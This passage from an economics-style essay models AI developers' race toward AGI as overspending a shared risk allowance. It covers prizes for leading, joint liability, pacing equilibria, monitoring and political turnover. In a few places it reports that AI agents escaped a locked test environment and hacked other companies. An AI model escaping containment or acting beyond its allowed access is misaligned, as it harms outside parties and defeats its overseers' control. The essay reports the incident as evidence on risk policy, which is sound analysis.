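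Some leaders may also care about everyone who would die. This concern should make them count the whole loss, but Tan shows that it can give them another reason to race. Suppose a leader values the world's loss at 10,000 and believes that its own AGI would be two percentage points more likely to be safe than the rival's. Going first then seems to save 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, as much as the whole prize in the example. This motive grows with how much the leader cares about the world. Two rivals can both reason this way, though at most one can be right about having the safer system.

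### Using the allowance before others do

A risk allowance with a firm total but no individual quotas gives developers a reason to use it early, just as a common treasury gives interest groups a reason to spend early. Suppose five developers share an allowance of 1% over ten years, and after five years they will split whatever remains equally. Each developer values the two halves of the decade equally, and the value it gets from risk is logarithmic in the amount it uses. A developer that leaves some of the allowance unused in the first half will get back only a fifth of it in the second.

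In equilibrium each developer uses a sixth of the allowance in the first five years, which leaves a sixth for all five to share in the next five. The best plan would be to use half in each period. With *N* developers, the fraction they use in the first half is

N / (N + 1)

The developers never exceed the total ceiling, so nobody breaks the rule. But they have used 83% of the decade's allowance by the midpoint, and must then either nearly stop using it or persuade someone to raise the ceiling.

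Using the allowance early is more wasteful for risk than for money, because safety research can make the same step less dangerous later. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. A step that uses 0.10 points of the allowance today might use less than 0.04 points next year. It would therefore be better to do the safety work early and take the dangerous steps late. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. But a developer that waits for safer methods leaves room in the allowance that its rivals can use meanwhile. Lane and Tornell's groups had the same problem with capital they left in the shared economy.

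The AI Futures Project proposes a monthly ceiling for each company, which avoids the rush because no company can use another's allowance. But any unused allowance expires at the end of the month, so a company gains nothing by saving it. Individual quotas that developers could carry forward would reward waiting, as long as nobody else could claim the savings.

### Losses that a company cannot pay

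Courts normally make those who cause harm pay for it, which would be a way to make developers take the public's losses into account. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone could use AI to deploy an even worse virus. No AI company could cover such a loss, so the victims would bear whatever it could not pay.

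Suppose a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $16 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowered the probability of this damage by one percentage point would save society an expected $160 billion but the company only $10 billion. If the precaution cost $20 billion, the company would have no financial reason to take it. It would also gain nothing from a measure that limited the damage to $2 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

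Friedman proposes that the other leading AI companies jointly pay what the responsible company cannot. Each would owe a share proportional to its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. The idea comes from the funds through which American insurers cover an insolvent competitor's obligations.

If the example had five companies worth $1 trillion each, the four not responsible for the damage would now have $4 trillion at stake. The $20 billion precaution would save them an expected $40 billion, so they would have reason to demand it or even help pay for it. The responsible company's own liability doesn't change, since it could already lose everything, but its rivals now want to watch it. A $100 billion precaution would benefit society but still not be worthwhile for the industry, because $11 trillion of the damage would still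 fall on the public.

A company might also take more risk if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company use up its own money first. But bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or let a more careless competitor buy the company's assets, so Friedman also considers starting the joint payments earlier and treating them as loans.

Joint liability has other practical difficulties:

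- **Courts must first find a company liable.** If they rarely do, its rivals have little to fear.
- **Rivals need permission to cooperate.** Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.
- **Riskiness is hard to measure.** Computing power and revenue mostly measure a company's size, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one.
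- **Someone must decide who belongs.** Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, lists this among the open design questions. A foreign developer beyond the reach of the courts would pay nothing, but could still cause a catastrophe.

Liability imposed after the event cannot deter developers from risking extinction, since nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Tan therefore suggests that developers hand over collateral before they deploy AGI. A developer would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

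In Tan's model, the first developer to deploy would act in both rivals' interest only if the collateral were worth twice what each would lose in a global catastrophe, which is more than any company or government could post. A smaller amount would still make going first less attractive, but a developer that expected to gain total dominance might accept losing the money.

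## The view that developers race because of the prize for leading

AI developers compete for customers, investors and perhaps political power, and much of what one gains by being ahead, the others lose. On this view, they would race even if each had to take into account all the danger it created. By contrast, a ministry can't win total dominance by overspending its budget. Its overspending leaves other ministries with a larger bill, but one region's new road doesn't make another region's school worth less.

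A change to the five-district example shows how a race for a prize differs from a common pool. Suppose each district pays for all of its own spending, and the government awards a prize of 250 to one district. A district's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The prize raises each district's spending from 10 to 50. Since all five increase their spending equally, nobody's chances change, and each district ends up 23.9 worse off than if all had spent 10, the same loss as when they shared the bill.

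Overspending looks identical whether a common pool or a prize for leading causes it, but the remedies differ. Making each district pay its own bill reduces overspending from a common pool but not from a prize, while dividing the prize equally helps only when the prize is the cause. A binding limit on spending works in both cases.

People in the industry mostly describe AI development as a contest. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and argues that coordinated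 pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. These statements are weak evidence about why developers race, since people are more comfortable blaming rivals than admitting that they ignore harm to others.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) presents an early model of this kind. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

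A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the other teams. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε × *se*/µ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, and the chance of disaster is then

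1 − µ / (en)

or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*. With µ and *e* both at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk at all and five take a 60% risk.

When *e* is 0, no team cuts safety, however many teams there are, even though a disaster would still ruin all of them. Sharing the danger doesn't by itself lead teams to take more risk in this model, because speed is useful only for beating the others.

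Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as it can without losing its lead, so its AI is least safe when the runner-up is close behind.

If developers race because of the prize, sharing it should slow them down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the two teams in the 50% example pledge half the prize and value donated money at 60% of money they keep. Success is now worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser, instead of 1 and 0. With less to gain from winning, the teams choose more safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

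Each team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.44, so both have reason to sign. Whether they would keep the promise is less certain because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a firm with such profits might have the power to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to enforce it.

### The price of one more month

Because speed has no other benefit in that model, it cannot separate the prize's effect on a race from that of the hazard externality. Gan includes both. Three developers each devote 5% of their computing power to safety research and divide the rest between capability research and customers. More capability research shortens the time spent living with dangerous systems, but it also leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

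A catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth Π. Each month that a developer arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time.

Suppose *B* is 1 and Π is 3. With equal chances, each developer expects its own business plus a third of the prize, or 2 in total. A developer that arrives one month later than planned, while its rivals keep to their dates, loses in two ways:

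- **Discounting.** Everything it hopes to gain comes a month later, which reduces its value by *r*, or 0.25%.
- **The contest.** Its chance of winning falls by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. That share of the prize is worth 0.05, which is 2.5% of the 2 it expected.

The delay therefore costs 2.75% of the developer's expected value, and has to improve its chance of survival by at least as much. But a developer that slows down alone reduces only the third of the danger that it creates. It will accept the delay only if the same delay by all three would lower the accumulated hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. For *N* developers, the threshold is

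Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the developers could win or keep, here a half. Of the 8.3 points, discounting accounts for 0.25, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5.

A common rule delays all three developers equally, so it doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, and its threshold reflects the danger from all of them. That threshold is *r*, or 0.25 points. Racing developers therefore reject a month's delay unless it brings 33 times the safety benefit they would require under a common rule.

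The table shows what happens when full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The length in the second row comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Threshold (points) | Capability research | Dangerous stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates for the industry | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
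| No contest, but each counts only a third of its danger | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even the tiny share in the last row, which looks almost like a pause, eventually allows a lot of research, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. Most of the benefit takes years to arrive. If the developers would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

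The prize for leading matters a great deal in Gan's model, even though it is only half of the total value, whereas Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. Reducing Gan's prize to a quarter of the total value lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and halving κ has the same effect. Doubling κ makes the developers use all the computing power they can for capability research, and the chance rises to 81%.

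More rivals also strengthen the contest. If the total danger at a given speed stays the same, going from two developers to four raises the threshold from 5.0 points to 10.6 and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. If each new developer instead adds a full hazard of its own, the contest's part of the threshold peaks at three developers, but the total risk still rises with each additional developer up to five, the most Gan calculated.

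### How much of the danger comes from the prize

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Ending only the contest lowers it by 63 points, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the difference.

But suppose that each developer first has to take into account all the danger it creates for the industry, while the prize for leading remains. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 33%. Ending the contest after that lowers it to 6%, and this second drop is only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the contest explains about 65% of the reduction.

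The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The prize alone would make a developer demand a safety benefit of 2.5 points for each month of delay. This rises to 7.5 points because the developer counts only a third of the danger it creates. About 5 of the 8.3 points therefore exist only because both forces are present, and assigning them to either force is arbitrary.

The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest for the prize explains 69% of the difference when it is counted first and 20% when it is counted second. The average is 44%, so in this case the hazard externality explains more of the difference than the contest does.

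This happens because Gan assumes that developers race at the same speed in both cases and works out how strong the prize must be to explain it. When AI is less dangerous, developers gain less by waiting, so a weaker prize is enough to make them hurry. The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more reason they therefore have to blame the prize. Below a full-speed chance of about 12%, Gan's model can explain without any prize why developers would devote half their computing power to capability research.

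Gan treats 25% as a cautious lower estimate. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%, but they aren't directly comparable because they aren't conditional on full-speed development through the most dangerous stage.

### Restraint, openness and safety spending

A developer that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk, mostly through its own restraint. If its rivals kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. Their response lowers it further, to 57%.

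The rivals' response is weak because one developer's restraint affects the others in two opposite ways. Each rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But its chance of winning has also moved closer to 50%, where an extra month of lead makes the most difference, which is a reason to speed up. With Gan's numbers, these effects cancel out when a developer slows down only slightly, so its rivals would not respond. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

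A careful developer may influence its rivals in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that other companies can adopt the safety methods a careful developer publishes, and that they take more interest in a responsible practice when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. Gan's model leaves out these effects. If enough recruits and customers prefer careful companies, caution helps a developer win the contest. But Amodei's evidence is Anthropic's own experience, and Amodei still wants legislation that would pace the whole industry.

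In theory, instant publication would be far more powerful. If every developer published its capability findings as soon as it made them, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would advance all three equally. Each would then provide a third of the industry's speed and create a third of its danger. It would have no more reason to hurry than a district has to overspend when it gets a fifth of a project's benefits and pays a fifth of the bill. In Gan's model, the three developers slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to.

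The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning in a proposal to make companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, such as 25%, on safety research that they must publish. A company that used this share to improve its models' capabilities would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would therefore have less need to decide which research counts as safety research, which the group expects regulators to find very difficult.

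In practice, publication would fall short of Gan's ideal. Developers could publish late or keep their best findings private, which would restore part of the contest, and foreign rivals would learn from whatever they did publish. Partial openness could even make the race more dangerous. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where capabilities are public, the leader is least careful when its lead is small, so helping the others almost catch up would reduce safety.

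More safety research lowers the risk, but developers partly offset the gain by racing faster. If all three had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%.

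Better safety methods have the same effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But each month of delay would then prevent less danger, so the developers would speed up, and the chance would be 66%. Across the improvements Gan examined, this speeding up cancels 26–34% of the gain.

Audits that set no speed limit, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, leave developers with an incentive to race. Gan concludes that such audits can lower the risk but will not slow the race. Even so, a reduction in risk from 75% to 53.6% is slightly more than one developer could achieve by slowing down alone. Gan models audits only as more or better safety research, and so does not estimate how often auditors would catch a dangerous system.

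### What the numbers rest on

Gan's figures describe a hypothetical race. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan added other assumptions, including the size of the prize and how quickly computing power grows.

Most of these inputs make less difference than one might expect. When Gan changes one input at a time, ending the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Among these cases, the average over the two orders falls below half only where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The contest explains less when that chance is lower still. Ending it first closes 58% of the gap when the chance is 20%, and 35% when it is 15%.

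Gan's measure of the contest is a more serious problem. Gan assumes that developers use half their computing power for capability research, then chooses the κ that makes this their best decision. At that speed, a month's delay would lower the accumulated hazard by 8.3 points. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 points of this, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest by default, so anything else that makes developers hurry would be mistaken for a prize.

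Impatience could also explain the race. Without any contest, the developers would race just as fast if they discounted the future by 33% a year instead of 3%. A manager with about a one-in-four chance of losing the job each year might be that impatient, much like a government that expects to lose the next election. If equally impatient developers chose a common rule together, they would accept a 33% chance of catastrophe. The hazard externality would then explain the whole difference between that and the 75% chance in the race.

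Developers may also hurry because they think AI is safer than Gan assumes. A developer that put the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 5% would see little reason to wait, with or without a prize. Observers could tell these motives apart by watching what a developer does once it has a secure lead. A developer racing for the prize should slow down, because an extra month of lead hardly improves its chance of winning, while one that is impatient or thinks there is little danger should keep going.

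Developers' reactions to accidents also test this view. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because they leave the prize intact. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training, and that Altman later said the industry might have to pace development. Even a temporary pause is hard to explain if only the prize matters. It would make more sense if OpenAI had learned that its systems were more dangerous than it thought.

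Gan's model also ignores revenue from current customers, which gives real developers a reason to use less of their computing power for research. It leaves out losses outside the industry as well, so it understates the common-pool part of the problem.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of five developers, that those losses are 99 times the industry's own, and that the public gains nothing from getting the technology sooner. Even with the prize intact, a developer that had to count the whole loss would accept a month's delay to cut accumulated hazard by only about 0.03 points, roughly a ninth of the cut that Gan's common rule requires. In that case, making developers count the whole loss would slow them more than abolishing the prize would.

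## The view that a shared danger restrains developers

A government that expects to lose the next election can borrow and leave the debt to the winner, but an AI developer can't pass on a catastrophe in the same way, because a catastrophe would end its own profits too. On this view, even developers that care only about profit will slow down without a regulator once the danger is large enough. Deficit bias would then be a poor model for the largest AI risks.

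### What a developer has to lose

A company that earns 1 a year forever, and discounts the future at 5% a year, is worth 20. Suppose a new model would raise its value to 22 but carries a one-off chance *q* of a catastrophe that destroys the company. Releasing it raises the company's expected value only if (1 − *q*) × 22 is more than 20, so the company should refuse any risk above about 9%, even if it cares about nobody else. A political party that is certain to lose office has no such limit in the simple turnover model, where it borrows all of the next period's revenue because the repayment will come out of its rival's projects.

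This restraint depends on the developer having something to lose. A struggling developer worth 2, which could be worth 4 if a gamble succeeds, would accept a risk of up to 50%. Its position is close to that of a government about to lose power. Restraint is also weaker when the harm is delayed. If a model escapes human control years after its release, the managers who released it may have sold their shares and left. The contrast with public debt is therefore sharpest for a profitable developer facing an immediate danger.

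### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when self-interest could keep two competing firms at a safe pace. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and sees what the other is doing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and that risk depends on how far above the threshold the leader is.

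A firm at full speed raises its own profit by α a year and lowers its rival's by β a year. Since α is larger than β, both gain when they advance together. The firms can race, with both at full speed, or pace, with both moving at speed *g* and staying on the threshold.

The boundaries between these outcomes are easiest to see if the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Compared with pacing, racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the yearly growth of each firm's profit. Both firms therefore prefer pacing when

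λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

A firm that is ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profit. It gains from slowing down alone only when

λ > (1 − g)α

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally harmful.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 15%, *g* is 0.5 and the firms discount the future at 6% a year. The boundaries are then 2.5% and 10% a year. The table gives each firm's value as a multiple of its current annual profit, if both start level on the threshold.

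| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 50 | 29 | Racing only |
| 5% a year | 17 | 29 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 8 | 29 | Pacing only |

At 1%, an agreement to pace would not last, because either firm can get at least the value of racing by going at full speed, whatever the other does. At 5%, both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race is best off racing too. This could explain why company leaders publicly call for pacing but do not slow down alone. A firm can sometimes slow down first without losing much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

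At 12%, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The danger depends only on the leader, so a leader on the threshold can keep both firms safe until its rival catches up.

In this model, if one firm pulls slightly ahead, the other speeds up until it has caught up, and then both return to the threshold. Pacing therefore doesn't depend on a punishment that the firms would rather call off, which was the weakness of the five districts' agreement. But it works only if the firms start close enough to the threshold. If safety is already far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so the leader keeps racing.

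Cooperation between the firms may also be unsafe. In part of the range where both racing and pacing are possible, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms profit more from taking turns to develop above the threshold than from pacing. The 5% example meets their conditions for this. Taking turns would expose everyone else to a danger that pacing avoids.

### What makes pacing easier or harder

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms on the threshold then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall to 1% and 4%, and a hazard of 5% rules out permanent racing. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

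A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race. Managers who expect to lose their jobs soon would therefore weaken this restraint. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as a cost of disaster. If firms also cared about other people's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

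Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys the result, after a fixed delay of *L* years. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before its rival notices. The rival can then switch to full speed too, but it can't go any faster, so it never closes the gap.

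Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the numbers above and a hazard of 2.6% a year, just over the lower boundary, pacing lasts only if the delay is at most four and a half months. The limit rises to 22 months at 3% and almost nine years at 5%. Firms can sustain pacing with any delay if the hazard is above the upper boundary, but cannot sustain it at all if the hazard is below the lower one.

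Developers could therefore benefit from letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. But their extension assumes a model is harmless until its developer deploys it. The OpenAI agents that escaped a locked test environment in 2026 are evidence against that assumption.

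### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of the two firms can only advance at full speed or stop for good. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped, and they keep the profits from whatever they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends, at the latest, when the hazard is so high that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stopped advancing. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

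But this limit can come late. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every year, and α and β are again 20% and 15%. Two firms that could commit to a joint stopping date would stop when the hazard reached α − β, or 5%, after 2.3 years, with a total risk of disaster of 5.6%. Without that commitment, each firm knows that its rival would continue past 5%, because 20% growth outweighs a 5% hazard. Both stop only when the hazard reaches 20%, after 4.3 years, with a total risk of 24%. A shared allowance of 1% would have run out after about nine months.

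Poor monitoring increases the danger. If a firm stops and its rival learns of this only after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses ground during the delay and the danger continues. When news is very slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which case a disaster is certain. When news is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side suffers losses while it holds out in the hope that the other will give in. The wait is roughly proportional to the delay in the news, so better monitoring shortens it.

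In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average, taking their unit of time as a year. Slow news alone therefore seems a weak explanation for an endless race. Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a reckless type that never stops, and news takes two years on average:

- **Below about a 9% chance that the rival is rational**, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
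- **Between 9% and 17%**, rational firms may stop immediately or never.
- **Above 17%**, an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50% trust, its probability is at most about 4%.

These levels of trust are low because the example is extremely dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. Faster news can also make stopping harder when trust is low, because a firm is then tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. At 8% trust, rational firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 28 months or less than seven months, but not if the delay is in between.

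The result also changes if the danger remains after development stops, for instance because a dangerous model is still in use. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard. Let λ′ be the yearly increase in the hazard from continuing, and *r* the discount rate. The firm stops when

α ≤ λ′ / (r + λ)

With α at 20% and *r* at 6%, a firm facing an annual hazard of 1% stops once continuing would add 1.4 percentage points to that hazard. A firm facing an annual hazard of 10% keeps going until continuing would add 3.2 points. The second firm has less future to protect, so a high but steady danger does not restrain it.

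### When the loss cancels out

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about shared danger, because a catastrophe in that model harms a developer equally whether it leads or follows. Take the earlier example, with a 60% chance that AGI is safe, a deployment cost of 10 and a loss of 200 for each rival in a catastrophe, but reduce the prize from 200 to 100. The first to deploy then expects

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30

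The follower expects to lose 80, so each rival prefers to go first and take a smaller expected loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from about 17, above which going first is better than following, to 150, where deployment breaks even. If each rival lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 200, the region would extend to 683. A worse catastrophe therefore means that rivals expect to lose from more races, but it doesn't stop them from racing in any.

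Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive striking becomes. A developer that refrains from deploying AGI still faces the danger if its rival deploys.

Most of the disagreement comes from this "if". Suppose a developer thinks that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability *q* and otherwise nothing will happen. Its expected loss from waiting is 80*q*, so it should deploy only if *q* is above 37.5%. If the catastrophe would instead cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 350 from deploying and 400*q* from waiting, so the threshold rises to 87.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore deters developers unless they are almost certain that their rival will deploy anyway.

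In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), a large enough danger makes cooperation stable. Tan explains this result by pointing out that the model examines the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating. The two results may describe different stages of the same race. Tan also expects monitoring to help at first, since a leader that knows its rival is far behind has time to be careful. Near the end of the race, monitoring could do harm, because a developer that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first.

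The value of second place also matters. The follower in Tan's model gets almost nothing and has no second chance, while a follower in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* keeps earning profits and can catch up.

The models also differ in who creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends only on the most advanced firm, so a leader can remove it by slowing down, for as long as the lead lasts. In Gan's model, three developers each create a third of the danger, so none of them can make the race safe alone. Each also chooses one research share for the whole race, so none can adjust its speed in response to the others. They race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months, which is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year. In the example with two firms and a threshold, firms would keep racing at that hazard only if a firm's own progress multiplied its profit more than sixfold every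 year. That would be extraordinary for most companies, though perhaps not during an intelligence explosion.

Restraint is probably also easier with only two firms. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race at an expected loss only above the critical market size. But the limit in *Racing to Ruin* also holds with more firms if all of them can see who has stopped.

In several models of rival states, a large enough danger can also support restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the states think losing control would do little harm, racing is the only stable outcome. If they expect more harm, both racing and pausing can be stable, and if they expect very great harm, only pausing is. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses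 while the other races to overtake it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The two firms on the threshold face a trust dilemma when the hazard is 5% a year. At 1%, they prefer racing together to pacing together, so trust would not slow them down.

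### Why moderate risks use up the allowance

Self-interest restrains developers only when the danger threatens a large part of their expected profits, and a sensible allowance would limit risk to a far lower level. Suppose the two firms on the threshold share a ceiling of 1% over ten years. If the hazard is constant and no more than 0.1% a year, they stay within the ceiling even if they race. Between 0.1% and 2.5% a year, they race and exceed it. At 1% a year, for example, the ten-year risk is 9.5%. Between 2.5% and 10%, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10%, if they pace, they use none of the allowance.

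Moderate risks, too small to deter either firm, are therefore the most likely to cause overspending. The boundaries depend on the firms' profits and not on the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so a ceiling meant to protect the public could be far below the level of risk at which the firms would slow down by themselves.

A large risk can also build up from a series of small ones. A company should accept a 0.5% chance of ruin for a step that raises its value by 1%. Two such steps use up the 1% allowance, and twenty carry a combined risk of 9.5%. At each step the company compares the next gain with the next risk and ignores the risk it has already survived.

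For the same reason, a partial safety improvement can increase the total risk. If better safeguards reduced the hazard above the threshold from 12% to 2% a year, the two firms would switch from pacing to racing, and the ten-year risk would rise from zero to 18%. If the threshold itself advanced faster, the firms would have more reason to pace, because they would give up less by doing so.

Restraint also depends on what the firms believe about the danger. If both think the hazard is 2% a year when it is really 12%, they will race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years will be 70%.

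## Whether governments would overspend an AI risk allowance

A government that regulates AI companies is much like a strong finance minister. It has no model to sell, so it can count the danger that each company ignores and hold all the companies to one limit. But it may still ignore the danger to foreigners. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that cared only about its own citizens would count about 4% of the deaths from human extinction. If the country also kept all the gains from each risky step, and those gains were logarithmic as in the earlier examples, it would accept 25 times as much risk as is best for the world. Krogstrup and Wyplosz's independent council had the same weakness, because it still borrowed partly at foreigners' expense.

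### A danger that arrives after the leader has left

Short terms of office would make a government careless with a risk allowance only if the danger came after its leader had left. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in roughly the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

| Leader leaves office | Rise in capability while in office | Hazard while in office | Chance of catastrophe while in office |
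|---|---|---|---|
| Month 15 | About half | A quarter | 29% |
| Month 18 | All | All | 75% |

If the 18 months began in October 2027, a US president whose term ends in January 2029 would leave office at month 15, with half of the progress still to come. The next president would oversee that half, with three times the hazard.

Gan assumes that the danger comes late. If the hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, a leader who left at month 15 would face 83% of it, and short terms would hardly matter. Leaving office also wouldn't protect a leader from extinction, so they would ignore the last three months only if they cared more about blame and credit than about survival. Short terms therefore better explain carelessness about smaller disasters, which a former leader would probably survive.

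Short terms can even encourage delay. Suppose the leader who leaves at month 15 orders a one-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues but computing power doesn't grow. By Gan's formulas, the chance of a catastrophe during that leader's term falls from 29% to 21%, while the chance over the whole period falls only from 75% to 72%. The leader benefits mainly because the pause pushes more of the dangerous stage into the successor's term. A leader therefore has reason to slow down if they fear a disaster while in office, but to hurry if they want credit for finishing first.

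### Whether successors disagree about AI risk

Political turnover could make a government use up an allowance early. Suppose the allowance covers two terms, each party values only the AI projects it chooses itself, and that value is logarithmic in the risk it takes. A party with a probability *p* of re-election then uses this fraction of the allowance in the first term:

1 / (1 + p)

A party that is certain to stay uses half. One with even odds uses two-thirds, and one with a 25% chance uses 80%.

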